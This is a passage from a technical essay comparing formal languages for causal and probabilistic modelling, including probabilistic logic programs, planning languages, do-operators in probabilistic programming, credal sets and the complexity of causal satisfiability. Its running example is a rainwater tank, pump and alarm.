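We also need to know which outcomes the remaining rules allow. Rückschloß and Weitkämper count an outcome as possible only if it satisfies two principles. *Necessity*, which they take from Thomas Aquinas, requires the effect to follow whenever the cause is present. *Sufficiency*, from Leibniz, requires a cause for everything that happens. Facts from outside the model, such as the weather, need no cause within it, and neither do false statements.

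The difference between them matters most when rules form a loop. Anna and Kilian are drinking tea when the doorbell rings, and each will answer it if the other doesn't:

```
anna     if not kilian
kilian   if not anna
```

| Who answers | Necessity | Sufficiency | Weight as constraints | Probability as constraints | Probability as causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | fails | holds | 1 | 1/13 | 0 |
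| Anna | holds | holds | 4 | 4/13 | 1/2 |
| Kilian | holds | holds | 4 | 4/13 | 1/2 |
| Both | holds | fails | 4 | 4/13 | 0 |

The two columns on constraints show what happens in a *Markov logic network*, which treats rules as implications with weights. In this example, each implication that an outcome satisfies doubles the outcome's weight, and dividing by the total of 13 gives the probabilities. Anna and Kilian both answer the door with probability 4/13, although neither had a reason to go if the other was going. This happens because, as an implication, "Kilian answers if Anna doesn't" only means that at least one of them answers, and the other rule means the same. The language LP^MLN keeps the weights but discards outcomes that violate sufficiency. This excludes the outcome where both answer, leaving a probability of 1/9 that nobody answers and 4/9 for each person answering alone.

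ProbLog, a probabilistic logic programming language, puts all the randomness into independent facts and keeps the rules strict. The six lines about the pump are almost ProbLog already:

```
0.3::rain.
0.9::pump     :- rain.
0.1::pump     :- \+rain.
0.2::overflow :- rain, pump.
0.8::overflow :- rain, \+pump.
alarm         :- overflow.
```

Here `:-` stands for "if" and `\+` for "not". This program has no loop through negation, so the values of the random facts determine exactly one outcome. For all such programs, Rückschloß and Weitkämper prove that the causal reading agrees with the semantics of P-log, a related language.

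A loop through negation can produce several outcomes, and P-log divides the probability equally among them. Suppose Anna hears the bell with probability 2/3 and Kilian with probability 3/4, and only someone who hears it can answer. Anna alone hears it with probability 1/6. Both hear it with probability 1/2, and then each answers half the time, so Anna answers with probability 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12.

In a Halloween version of the example, Martina and Lukas are at the door and there is one bar of chocolate. If Kilian answers, he won't hand it over, but if Anna answers, either Martina or Lukas eats it. When both hosts hear the bell, there are now three possible outcomes: Kilian answers, Anna answers and Martina eats, or Anna answers and Lukas eats. P-log assigns each of these a probability of 1/3, which raises the overall probability that Anna answers to 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. If Martina decides not to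 eat any chocolate, that probability falls back to 5/12, so an intervention on who eats the chocolate changes the probability of who answers the door.

Rückschloß and Weitkämper avoid this by working through the program in causal order. They first resolve the loop between Anna and Kilian, then divide Anna's share between the two possible eaters. Anna's probability stays at 5/12 whatever happens to the chocolate. LP^MLN needs the same repair even without a loop. In another of their examples, which we can read as about rain and dust, the program contains "rain" and "dust if not rain", each with the weight that doubles. Adding the rule about dust changes the probability of rain from 2/3 to 4/7.

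The repair doesn't show who actually answers the door. The even split between Anna and Kilian reflects ignorance about who is quicker, because the theory treats all events as simultaneous. An earlier theory by Joost Vennekens and colleagues treats rules as steps in time. It gives no answer here because the result depends on which rule applies first. For a safety model, giving no answer seems preferable to making up a probability of one half.

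Rules can also allow no outcome at all. If the only rule for the alarm were "alarm if overflow and not alarm", an overflow would lead to a contradiction, and a reasoner might conclude that the tank can't overflow, which is the same problem as with the pliers. Rückschloß and Weitkämper exclude such programs by assumption. *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023), which handles counterfactuals in ProbLog, makes the stricter assumption that there is exactly one solution under every intervention, so it doesn't cover the two tea drinkers.

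### Actions in planning languages

A planning language describes what an agent can do. The best known is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott, the critic of misleading labels, and several colleagues designed in 1998 for a competition between planning programs. An action in PDDL has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects:

```
(:action start-pump
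  :parameters   (?p - pump)
  :precondition (and (has-power ?p) (not (running ?p)))
  :effect       (running ?p))
```

The `?p` is a placeholder, so this entry covers every pump on the site.

In ordinary logic, an entry that says what an action changes doesn't imply that everything else stays the same. If it is raining when an operator starts a pump, for example, it doesn't follow from the entry that it is still raining afterwards, though anyone would assume so. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the *frame problem* in 1969. An author could state separately everything that each action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 facts would take nearly 100,000 statements. PDDL instead uses a convention, inherited from an early planner called STRIPS, that an action changes only what its effects list.

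The convention requires the author to think of every consequence. Later versions of PDDL help by letting rules derive some facts from others, so that the alarm can follow from the overflow without appearing in any action. But an action can't directly change a derived fact, so the author can model someone cutting the wire only by foreseeing it and writing the rule as "alarm if overflow and not wire-cut". In a structural causal model, we can replace the alarm's equation even if its author didn't foresee the cut. The convention also assumes that nothing changes unless somebody acts, but rain can fill a tank without anyone acting. An extension called PDDL+ adds processes and events for such cases.

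The action `start-pump` is different from the intervention do(pump on). An action happens at a particular moment, so if the controller stops the pump a minute later, the operator has still carried out `start-pump`. The intervention do(pump on) disconnects the controller, so the pump keeps running. An intervention also doesn't have to be something an agent can do. We can write do(pump on) for a pump without power, or do(no rain), which no planner would include as an action.

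An action leaves every *fact* outside its effects unchanged, except derived facts, whereas an intervention leaves every other *mechanism* unchanged, so facts downstream of the variable can change. The overflow probability of 0.06 that we calculated for do(pump on) therefore applies to a plan that contains `start-pump` only if nothing will switch the pump off again, which has to be checked separately.

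### Overriding a running program

Here is the pump model as a program, where `flip(p)` is true with probability p:

```
def tank():
    rain     = flip(0.3)
    pump     = flip(0.9 if rain else 0.1)
    overflow = rain and flip(0.2 if pump else 0.8)
    alarm    = overflow
```

*On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard, 2018) defines an intervention on a program as holding a variable fixed for the whole run. We set the variable at the start and ignore every instruction that would change it. Under do(pump on), the second line of the program has no effect, and the tank overflows with probability 0.06, as in the structural causal model.

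The definitions come apart when a program reads a variable before it writes to it. Alf's neighbours Bea and Cam would both help if he were in trouble, but neither wants to go if the other is already helping. Each checks once, sets out if the other isn't there, and never checks again. Icard, in *From Programs to Causal Models*, writes this as a program of four lines, which with longer names looks like this:

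```
if trouble and not cam_helps:   bea_sets_out = True
if trouble and not bea_helps:   cam_sets_out = True
bea_helps = bea_sets_out
cam_helps = cam_sets_out
```

Every variable starts as false. If we set only `trouble` to true, both neighbours end up helping. If we set both `trouble` and `bea_helps` to true, `bea_helps` is already true when the second line runs, so Cam stays at home. We only set `bea_helps` to the value it would have reached anyway, but this changes what Cam does.

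This violates composition, one of Halpern's rules for causal reasoning. Composition can't fail in a system of equations, because any solution in which Bea helps is still a solution after we replace her equation with "Bea helps". But in a program, holding her value fixed from the start can interrupt the steps that would have brought Cam.

Very few principles of causal logic hold for programs in general. One is effectiveness, which means that if we set a variable to a value, it has that value at the end. Another is that whatever follows logically from the results of an intervention is also a result of it. For deterministic programs that always stop, each intervention also has exactly one result. Ibeling and Icard prove that these principles, together with propositional logic, are complete for such programs.

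The proof relies on the fact that a program can try to flip one of its own variables and then check whether the value changed. If it didn't, an intervention is holding the variable fixed, and the program can branch to code written for that case. This should worry anyone who tests a model by intervening on it, because the results of one intervention may not help predict the results of another.

Ibeling and Icard see the logic's weakness as useful flexibility. An image generator might produce clouds and blue sky when asked for a cityscape, but leave out the clouds when asked for a cityscape with blue sky. A framework for describing such systems should allow for that. They acknowledge that separate variables for Bea at the start and Bea at the end would remove the conflict in Alf's case, but they think requiring this everywhere is too strict. For a world model that people have to check, though,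 the stricter rule seems worth having. If a program writes each variable once, before anything reads it, then holding a variable at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing, so composition holds again. The pump program already follows this rule.

The main advantage of programs is that the number of variables can depend on what happens. Icard imagines an exam where every student turns out to have a pencil. Whether everyone would still have had one with five more students depends on why there were enough. Somebody may supply one for each student, or there may just have happened to be enough. A program can represent either case with no upper limit on the number of students.

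A counterfactual can involve variables that the actual run never created. In another of Icard's programs, a tortoise starts at position 1 and moves one step at a time. A hare starts at 0, and at each time step it has a 1/4 chance of jumping between one and seven steps. The program stops when the hare catches up. In one run the hare jumps one step at time 1, stays put at time 2 and jumps three at time 3, which brings it level with the tortoise at position 4. Suppose it hadn't moved at time 1. If we keep the other random choices, the hare is only at position 3 when the tortoise reaches 4, so the race continues into a fourth round, which the actual run didn't have. To catch up in that round, the hare has to jump at least two steps, and the chance of this is 1/4 × 6/7 = 3/14.

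*Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (Ibeling, 2018) generalizes this approach by treating a program as if it read all its coin tosses from an endless tape. Once the tape is fixed, every counterfactual about the program is either true or false, and its probability is the share of tapes on which it is true.

This freedom makes programs harder to check. Ibeling and Icard prove that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether a given intervention leads to a given result, because the program may never stop. Even drawing the causal diagram can be impossible. A computer can test whether one variable directly affects another by running the program with different values of the first while holding all other variables fixed. This search will eventually find an effect if there is one, but may otherwise go on forever. These problems don't arise for the pump program, which has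 four lines and no loops.

### Languages with a do-operator

A programmer can intervene by editing the code, but then each what-if question needs its own copy of the model. Tavares, Koppel and colleagues (2021), in *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models*, put a do-operator into a probabilistic programming language called OmegaC. The difficulty is that most languages discard the history of a value. Take these two lines:

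```
x = 0
y = x + 1
```

Most languages compute y immediately and store the number 1, so changing x afterwards has no effect on y. OmegaC stores the formula for y, along with the definitions in force when the program defined y. The expression `y | do(x → -1)` recomputes y from that record and gets 0, leaving the original y at 1. Tavares and colleagues prove that no local rewriting can translate do-expressions into the rest of the language, so designers can't add the operator later as an abbreviation.

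A counterfactual in OmegaC combines an intervention with a condition on what actually happened. Suppose a player picks the number 1, a machine draws a number from 0 to 6, and the player wins if the two are at most 1 apart. The player loses, and we want to know the probability that picking 4 would have won. Since the player lost, the machine must have drawn 3, 4, 5 or 6. A pick of 4 wins against 3, 4 and 5, so the probability is 3/4. OmegaC applies the condition to the original game and the intervention to a copy that uses the same draw.

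The operator can also set a variable to an expression instead of a constant. For the pump, `do(pump → flip(0.9))` could describe a manual switch that fails one time in ten. *Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis* (2019) treats any edit to a program's code as an intervention. Such edits can describe almost any experiment, but a reader has to check them as carefully as the model.

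The research organisation Basis develops ChiRho, an extension of the probabilistic language Pyro that intervenes on whole programs. The call `do(tank, {"pump": True})` returns a new program in which the pump is on. Basis' *Causal probabilistic programming without tears* demonstrates this on an invented population in which stress leads to both smoking and cancer. Cancer is 47 percentage points more common among smokers than among non-smokers, but only five points more common if everybody has to smoke than if nobody can.

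ChiRho's operator acts on a program's named random draws. The last line of the pump program, `alarm = overflow`, is an ordinary assignment, so the programmer would have to turn it into a named step before an intervention could silence the alarm. Basis advertises that users can write a program with no causal meaning in mind and add interventions afterwards. This is convenient, but a programmer who only wants to reproduce the site's log could write the model in which the pump causes the rain. ChiRho would still apply the intervention, and would return 0.159 for do(pump on) instead of 0.06.

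The languages also give different answers to the manager's question of whether the pump would have prevented last night's overflow. In OmegaC, `flip(p)` amounts to comparing a random number with p, and the actual and imagined nights share their random numbers, so the answer for the program above is 0.25. ChiRho by default makes a fresh draw for anything downstream of the intervention, which gives 0.20. As Basis' *Design Notes* acknowledges, the two worlds may then have independent noise, which breaks with the classical definition of a counterfactual. To get 0.25, the programmer has to rewrite the program so that the random number is a separate variable that the pump doesn't affect. ProbLog also gives 0.20, in its case because each of the two overflow rules has its own random fact.

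All three languages have precise semantics and give 0.06 for do(pump on), but essentially the same text doesn't produce the same counterfactual answer in all of them. Anyone who wants to use a model to investigate accidents has to know how its language shares randomness between the actual and the imagined case.

### Holding a variable fixed in a differential equation

A differential equation gives the rate at which a variable changes. To hold a variable fixed, Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, start it at a target value, replace its rate with zero and leave the other equations unchanged. They arrive at this by imagining a device that measures the variable and pushes it back whenever it moves away from the target. As the push becomes infinitely strong, the other influences on the variable become negligible.

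One of their examples is a standard model of rabbits and wolves, in which a, b, c and d are positive constants:

```
rate of change of rabbits  =   rabbits × (a − b × wolves)
rate of change of wolves   =  −wolves × (c − d × rabbits)
```

Left alone, the two populations rise and fall forever. Now suppose gamekeepers hold the number of wolves constant by shooting or importing them. If there are more than a/b wolves, the rabbits die out, and if there are fewer, the rabbits multiply without limit. At exactly a/b, the number of rabbits stays wherever it started. (The paper gives extinction as the stable result for every number except a/b, which overlooks the unlimited growth.)

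People often only want to know where a system settles, so they set every rate to zero and solve, which loses information about interventions. With both populations above zero, the rabbits' equation becomes wolves = a/b and the wolves' equation becomes rabbits = c/d. The gamekeepers override the wolves' equation, so a model of them should replace rabbits = c/d. Someone who sees only the results might replace wolves = a/b instead, because it seems to be the equation about wolves. Mooij and colleagues therefore label each equilibrium equation with the variable whose rate it came from. The labels let us predict the new equilibrium whenever the system settles in one place regardless of where it started. Weights joined by springs, with some friction, do this. If someone clamps one weight, the labelled equations give the positions where the others come to rest, even though neighbouring weights pull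 on each other.

Many systems settle into an equilibrium that depends on where they started. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) studies a common chemical reaction in which an enzyme binds to a substrate to form a complex, then releases a product and becomes free again. Substrate flows in steadily and product flows out. The reaction neither creates nor destroys enzyme, so the free and bound amounts always add up to the starting amount. With the reaction rates from the paper's simulation, the bound amount settles at 0.36, so 0.64 remains free if we start with 1 unit of enzyme, and 1.64 if we start with 2.

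No structural causal model of the four concentrations can represent how the equilibrium depends on the starting amount of enzyme. The model's equation for the substrate must give the level at which the substrate settles when the other three concentrations are held fixed, and the other three equations are determined the same way. None of the four contains the starting amount of enzyme, and together they have many solutions, so the model doesn't determine which one occurs. Some interventions also have no equilibrium to predict, because holding the amount of bound enzyme at any value other than 0.36 makes the difference between substrate and free enzyme grow or shrink forever.

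Blom and colleagues propose *causal constraints models*, in which each equation is listed with the interventions under which it holds. For example, the law that free and bound enzyme add up to a constant holds unless someone sets one of the two amounts. The ideal gas law, which links the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, holds under every intervention. These models cover more than the constraints of Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, which must hold under every intervention. Blom and colleagues concede that they don't yet have a diagram as easy to read as the usual one.

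Even a system with a single equilibrium can make do(X = x) ambiguous. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, uses a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Once the level is steady, three laws hold:

```
balance:   outflow   =  inflow
drain:     outflow   =  drain area × √pressure
weight:    pressure  =  gravity × depth
```

In convenient units, let the inflow be 2 and the drain area and gravity both be 1. Then the outflow is 2, and the pressure and depth are both 4. What happens if someone holds the depth at 9?

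| How they do it | Law they override | Pressure | Outflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep adding water with a bucket | balance | 9 | 3 |
| Keep adjusting the plug | drain | 9 | 2 |
| Somehow separate pressure from depth | weight | 4 | 2 |

A structural causal model must assign one equation to each variable, and only one assignment works here. Outflow is the only unknown in the balance law, so that law must be assigned to outflow. That leaves the drain law for pressure and the weight law for depth. The standard do(depth = 9) therefore replaces the weight law and gives the bottom row, which nobody could bring about with a bucket or a plug. Depth is a well-defined variable, unlike total cholesterol, which made the earlier example ambiguous because it combines two substances.

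Mooij's solution is to name both the law and the variable, as in do(balance: depth = 9). The diagram then needs a node for each equation as well as each variable. This is close to how engineers work in Modelica, a modelling language in which they write equations without a direction and software works out the order for solving them. Someone who asks a model what happens when the rainwater tank stays at 2 metres would likewise have to specify whether the operator controls the inlet or the outlet.

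## Uncertainty: chance, ignorance and sets of probabilities

The pump model gives rain a probability of 0.3, as if somebody had measured it. On a new site nobody has, so the author will probably fill in a guess, and the text will look just like one based on thirty years of records. To avoid this, a language needs different notation for different kinds of uncertainty:

```
overflow   with probability 0.2                    if rain and pump
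pump       on or off, no probability given
rain       with probability between 0.2 and 0.4
```

The first line describes chance, where the outcome is random and the author knows the probability. The second leaves the outcome open, which computer scientists call *nondeterminism*. The operator decides about the pump for reasons outside the model, and writing 0.5 would be an unchecked claim about the operator's habits. In the third line, rain is random, but the author knows only a range for its probability. A few years of records would narrow that range if the climate is stable, whereas a record of the operator's past choices wouldn't limit what the operator can choose tonight.

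### Probabilities of worlds and proportions of things

The usual way to combine logic with probability starts from *possible worlds*, complete descriptions of how things could be. The pump model's four yes-or-no variables allow 16 worlds. Six have a probability above zero, and the alarm sounds in two of those, with probabilities 0.054 and 0.024. The probability of a statement is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true, so the probability that the alarm sounds is 0.078, as before.

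"One tank in ten leaks" is a different kind of statement, because it gives a proportion of tanks. Halpern's *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability* (1990) defines one logic for such proportions, another for degrees of belief such as "Tweety the bird flies with probability above 0.9", and a third that combines the two.

Neither kind of statement implies the other. Suppose a site has 100 tanks from one factory, and there is a 10% chance that the factory used a bad sealant in all of them. Each tank then leaks with probability 0.1, but either all the tanks leak or none do, so there is no possible world in which exactly ten leak. *Probability Distributions over Possible Worlds* made the general point that attaching probabilities to logical sentences is an awkward way to express statistics. An author who writes "tanks leak with probability 0.1" should therefore have to choose which kind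 of statement is meant, because the difference matters a great deal to an insurer of the whole site.

Full first-order logics of probability are too expressive for any program to answer every question. Halpern shows that in general no set of axioms can be complete for them. A program can still decide which statements are always true if the probabilities are over things and the language has only properties of single things, such as "leaks". Adding one relation between two things, such as "is upstream of", makes the question undecidable. Restricting the arithmetic doesn't help much, since Speranski and Grefenshtein (2026), in *On the complexity of first-order logics of probability*, obtain the same lower bounds on difficulty for small fragments without addition or multiplication.

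### When nobody knows how many things there are

All these examples assume, as a database does, a complete list of tanks with a different name for each. Russell (2015), in *Unifying Logic and Probability*, calls a language *open-universe* if it drops both assumptions. In BLOG, a language for open-universe probability models, an author writes *number statements*, which give a probability distribution for how many objects of some type exist. For the tank, where nobody has a full list of the ways water can get in, a number statement might look like this:

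```
number of hidden inlets   0, 1 or 2, equally likely
each inlet causes a dry-weather overflow with probability 0.1 per night
```

With these numbers, the tank overflows on a dry night with probability (0 + 0.1 + 0.19) / 3, or about 0.097. If it does overflow, the model implies that there is at least one inlet, even though no sensor reported one. The probability that there are two rises from 0.33 to 0.66.

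The number of possible worlds grows quickly. Russell's small example, with up to three earthquake regions and up to four houses in each, has 317,680,374 worlds with a probability above zero. Open-universe models have still been useful in practice. NET-VISA, which is used to look for nuclear tests in seismic data, infers how many events occurred from detections, 90% of which are false alarms. In 2009 the United Nations' automated bulletin missed 27.4% of the 27,294 events between magnitudes 3 and 4, while NET-VISA missed 11.1%.

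A well-formed BLOG model defines exactly one probability distribution. Russell contrasts this with an older approach in which authors assert probabilities of separate sentences. Each assertion rules out some distributions, but more than one usually remains. One remedy is to pick the remaining distribution with maximum entropy, which is roughly the most evenly spread. If the chance of rain lies between 0.2 and 0.4, this method picks 0.4 because it is the value in that range closest to 0.5. That reason seems to have nothing to do with the weather. An author who knows only the range may do better to keep all the distributions consistent with it.

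### Checking a limit against every distribution

A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that an author keeps because the evidence doesn't single one out. Most definitions also require it to be convex, meaning any mixture of two distributions in the set is in the set too. An event's *lower* and *upper* probabilities are the lowest and highest probabilities that distributions in the set give it.

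For the pump, let the chance of rain be anything from 0.2 to 0.4 and keep the other numbers:

| Chance of rain | Overflow under do(pump on) | Overflow under do(pump off) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The chance of overflow is proportional to the chance of rain, so it's enough to check the two ends of the range. If the specification limits the chance of overflow to 0.10, every distribution in the set meets the limit with the pump running, and none does with it off. An engineer can therefore approve the plan to run the pump without settling the argument about rain. If nobody knows whether the operator will run the pump, the chance of overflow ranges from 0.04 to 0.32, and the engineer can't give approval.

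With a stricter limit of 0.05, running the pump passes for some distributions and fails for others. The original model, with rain at exactly 0.3, would have reported a failure. Using the set is more accurate, because the evidence doesn't settle whether the plan passes. The plan passes if the chance of rain is below 0.25, so a better estimate of that chance could settle the matter. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme adopted this standard of proof in 2024, when it asked for limits on harm that hold for every model in a class.

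New evidence can widen a range of probabilities, an effect called *dilation*. Suppose a tank is full with probability 0.5. A light is supposed to come on when the tank is full, but an electrician may have wired it backwards, and nobody can put a probability on that. If the light is on, the tank is full only if the wiring is right. If the light is off, the tank is full only if the wiring is wrong. Either way, checking the light changes the probability that the tank is full from 0.5 to anything between 0 and 1. This range is correct, but a reader who expects evidence to narrow it will think the software is broken. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) examines dilation, among other effects.

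### Which unknowns are shared

Sets of distributions cause more trouble when people join models. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether tonight's water goes to tank A or tank B. A valve is stuck, and nobody knows whether it is open or shut. If it is open, tank A would overflow if it got the water, but tank B wouldn't. If it is shut, the reverse is true. The chance of an overflow tonight is exactly 0.5, because whether the valve is open or shut, the water has a 0.5 chance of going to the tank that would overflow.

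Now suppose two teams each model one tank. Each correctly reports that its tank, if it gets the water, overflows with a probability between 0 and 1. Averaging the two ranges gives 0 to 1 again, and the combined model no longer shows that both tanks depend on the same valve.

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, trace this problem to the notation. They study a tiny language with two sources of uncertainty. The command `bernoulli` tosses a fair coin, and `knight` draws from a fresh urn of balls marked true and false in unknown proportions. Here is the valve in that language, where the result is true if a tank overflows:

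```
valve ← knight
coin  ← bernoulli
if coin then valve else not valve
```

Anyone who reads or tidies up such programs will want to rely on some simple rules. Two draws that don't depend on each other can change places, a draw that nobody uses makes no difference, and a line in front of an "if" can move into both of its branches. So we can move the first line into the branches, which leaves a separate `knight` in each. Nothing in the text now shows that the two draws come from the same urn. If we rename the second one and move both back to the top, we get

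```
valve1 ← knight
valve2 ← knight
coin   ← bernoulli
if coin then valve1 else not valve2
```

This is a different situation, in which the two valves are unrelated and the chance of overflow can be anything from 0 to 1. Every step followed the rules, so any semantics that satisfies them must give the two programs the same meaning.

Naming the urns solves this. If the first program uses `knight(a)`, both copies keep the name `a` when the line moves into the branches, so they still refer to one valve. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that joining programs this way never gives wider ranges than joining the sets directly, and sometimes gives narrower ones. They also prove that the names are necessary, because treating any more programs as equal would either merge different sets of distributions or break the rules for joining.

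When separately written models are combined, their names are treated as different by default. If two teams' tanks share a valve, someone has to notice and connect them. The accident investigation raised the same question about noise, where the answer depended on whether one random number or two produced the overflow. The language is still very small and has no recursion, so it is more a design for handling unknowns than a tool for modelling a water system.

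The same bookkeeping decides whether a range is of any use. Suppose ten tanks each overflow with a probability between 0.04 and 0.08 when their pumps are running. The chance that at least one overflows depends heavily on what the model contains about how they are related:

| What the model assumes | Chance that at least one tank overflows |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how the tanks are related | 0.04 to 0.80 |
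| Ten independent tanks in different regions | 0.34 to 0.57 |
| The same rain for all ten, otherwise independent | 0.18 to 0.36 |

The first range is the safest, since it is right if either of the others is, but it is nearly useless because it can't show that the site meets a limit of 0.5. An author can avoid being wrong by making every range wide, but then no plan passes and people will start ignoring the checker. If the ranges are too narrow, the true distribution may lie outside the set. A guarantee for every distribution in the set then doesn't apply to the true one, and no calculation inside the model can reveal this.

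### What causal questions add to the cost

A checker often has to decide whether a claim follows from some measured probabilities and causal assumptions, without a complete model. The claim follows if no structural causal model satisfies those probabilities and assumptions but makes the claim false. The underlying problem is *satisfiability*, which means determining whether any model makes a given set of statements true.

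The languages that researchers have compared all consist of inequalities joined with "and", "or" and "not", such as

```
P(rain) ≤ 0.4   and   P([pump ← on] overflow) ≤ 0.1
```

The languages differ in their causal level and in how much arithmetic their inequalities allow. The causal level determines how many interventions a single event inside P( ) may involve: none (observing), one (intervening) or several (imagining). The table gives the complexity class that exactly matches the difficulty of each language when every variable has a fixed, finite range of values.

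| Arithmetic allowed | Observing | Intervening | Imagining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single probabilities, or sums of them | NP | NP | NP |
| Products as well | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ |
| Single probabilities or sums, with Σ | NP^PP | PSPACE | NEXP |
| Products as well, with Σ | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ |

Mossé, Ibeling and Icard (2021) showed in *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* that causal questions in the first two rows are no harder than probabilistic ones. NP here means as hard as satisfiability in propositional logic. The class ∃ℝ is at least as hard, and its standard problem is deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Comparing conditional probabilities is enough to raise the difficulty to ∃ℝ, even without explicit products.

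Their proof turns causal statements into statements about probabilities alone. A full description lists the value every variable would have under each intervention that a formula mentions. If the formula has a model, it has one in which the number of full descriptions with positive probability is no larger than the length of the formula. A program can guess these descriptions and replace each with a plain event, where the events are mutually exclusive.

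The third row adds Σ, the usual sign for summing over all values of a variable. With Σ, an author can add up a probability over every on-off combination of 20 pumps in one line instead of writing out 1,048,576 terms. Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues (2024), in *From Probability to Counterfactuals*, proved that the three levels then differ in computational complexity, on the widely held assumption that the classes in that row differ.

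At the observing level, Σ makes it possible to count the solutions of a logical formula, which is harder than finding one. At the intervening level, a single equation can require a statement to hold under every one of exponentially many interventions, while the other variables respond to each. The problem is then as hard as any that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time, but a program can still work through the interventions one by one. This no longer works at the imagining level, because one event may compare several interventions. The program may then need the whole model at once, which can be exponentially larger than the formula.

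Σ makes formulas shorter but doesn't let anyone state anything new, since an author could write out all the terms. Complexity theory measures difficulty relative to the length of the formula, so part of the jump comes from using a shorter notation that people can read. In the last row, with both Σ and products, the observing level is already so hard that causality adds no further difficulty.

*On Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning with Summation Operators* (Ibeling, Icard and Mossé, 2024) shows that satisfiability becomes undecidable if formulas may contain free variables, as in "for all values x and y", and the ranges of those variables are unrestricted. Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for working out the effects of interventions from observations, is normally written in this style.

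Drawing the causal diagram first makes the problem harder in the worst case, even though it rules out many models. Bläser, Dörfler and van der Zander (2025), in *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability*, find that with Σ and sums, fixing the diagram raises the intervening level from PSPACE to NEXP. A diagram asserts that certain variables are independent, and independence is a statement about products of probabilities, so the diagram brings in multiplication that the language had left out.

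A better option is to keep models small. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger, 2025) gives an algorithm for sums without Σ that covers all three levels. Its running time may grow very quickly with the number of variables and the number of values each can take, but when both are fixed, it grows only moderately with the length of the formula. For purely probabilistic statements, it's enough that each variable has few values and that the statements link the variables in a roughly tree-like pattern. This isn't enough for causal statements, and neither result holds once products are allowed. An author who wants guaranteed answers to causal questions therefore has a reason to limit each part of a model to a handful of variables.

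### What an approximate answer leaves out

Even with a complete model, exact probabilities can be too hard to compute. Mossé and colleagues note that finding the probability of a causal statement in a given model is a counting problem, and that for some very simple logical statements even a good approximation is hard to compute. Russell regards exact inference as usually infeasible for large models. The most general alternative is *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, or MCMC, in which a program moves at random from one possible world to another, visiting likely worlds more often, and reports how often the statement was true. Under suitable conditions the estimate converges to the correct probability as the run gets longer, but every run has to stop, and the theory generally doesn't show how close the estimate is at that point.

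This can fail badly in the miswired light example. Suppose the tank is full with probability 0.5, the wiring is backwards with probability 0.1, and the light is on. The correct probability that the tank is full is 0.9. Two worlds fit the evidence: a full tank with correct wiring, and an empty tank with reversed wiring. A program that changes one fact at a time can't get from one world to the other, because changing either fact alone would turn the light off. It stays in the world it started in and gives the probability of a full tank as 1 or 0. Russell warns that hard constraints may prevent convergence in this way. A programmer who notices the problem can add a move that changes both facts at once.

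When there is no evidence to match, running a model many times from scratch avoids the trap and gives a statistical guarantee. If 3,000 independent runs produce no flood, we can be 95% confident that the model's chance of a flood is below about one in a thousand. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a flood. With a credal set, the program also has to find the worst distribution in the set, and if it misses that one, it will understate the risk.

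Russell wrote in 2015 that general-purpose inference for first-order languages was still too slow. A reply in Communications of the ACM objected that researchers in statistical relational learning, which the article hadn't mentioned, had developed many efficient algorithms. But a checker needs proven bounds as well as speed. NET-VISA can rely on approximate inference because seismologists can compare its results with those of denser regional networks. Nobody can check the estimated probability of a one-in-a-million flood that way. If the limit is 0.10, a proof that the chance of overflow is at most 0.09 is enough to approve the plan, even if it overstates the risk by half. An estimate of 0.06 with no bound on its error isn't enough, because the true chance could be above 0.10.

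## Joining small models into large ones, and one language or many

Nobody can read a model of an electricity grid from beginning to end, so a reader has to be able to trust one part after reading that part and a little around it. The language must therefore let authors divide a model into modules. Each module needs a declared *interface*, a list of the variables it shares with everything else, so that the reader knows where to stop. The language must also link a summary to the detailed model behind it, so that the reader can rely on the summary. When somebody changes a module, people must be able to trace which conclusions elsewhere might change.

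### Adding a power supply

The pump model takes for granted that the pump runs when someone switches it on. Suppose a second team models the power supply and finds that it fails on 5% of rainy days and never on dry ones. In an invented notation with modules, the combined model might look like this:

```
module supply    takes rain             gives power
  power      with probability 0.95   if rain
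  power                              if not rain

module tank      takes rain, running    gives overflow
  overflow   with probability 0.2    if rain and running
  overflow   with probability 0.8    if rain and not running

join
  rain       with probability 0.3, the same rain for both modules
  running    if switch and power
```

If the operator switches the pump on, the chance of overflow is now

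```
P(overflow | do(switch on))  =  0.3 × (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8)  =  0.069
```

compared with 0.06 before. The old variable "pump" has split into "switch" and "running". Setting "running" still gives 0.06, but no operator can do that during a power cut. Anyone who finds do(pump on) in an old report has to ask which of the two it meant.

The modules alone don't determine the 0.069. It also depends on assumptions about the joint, which the authors should state:

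- Both teams mean the same thing by rain. If the supply team counted only days with more than 10 mm, its 5% applies to fewer days than the tank team's 0.3.
- A pump without power is no worse than an idle one. This would be false if water could run back through it into the tank.
- Nothing else that matters uses this supply. If the alarm does, it stays silent in 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.8, or 1.2%, of all cases, which is about one overflow in six.
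- On rainy days, power cuts are unrelated to how bad the storm is. Suppose a single random number stands for the storm's severity, as in the earlier structural causal model. If the power fails only in storms that would flood the tank anyway, the answer goes back to 0.06. If it fails only in storms where the pump would have made the difference, the answer is 0.075.

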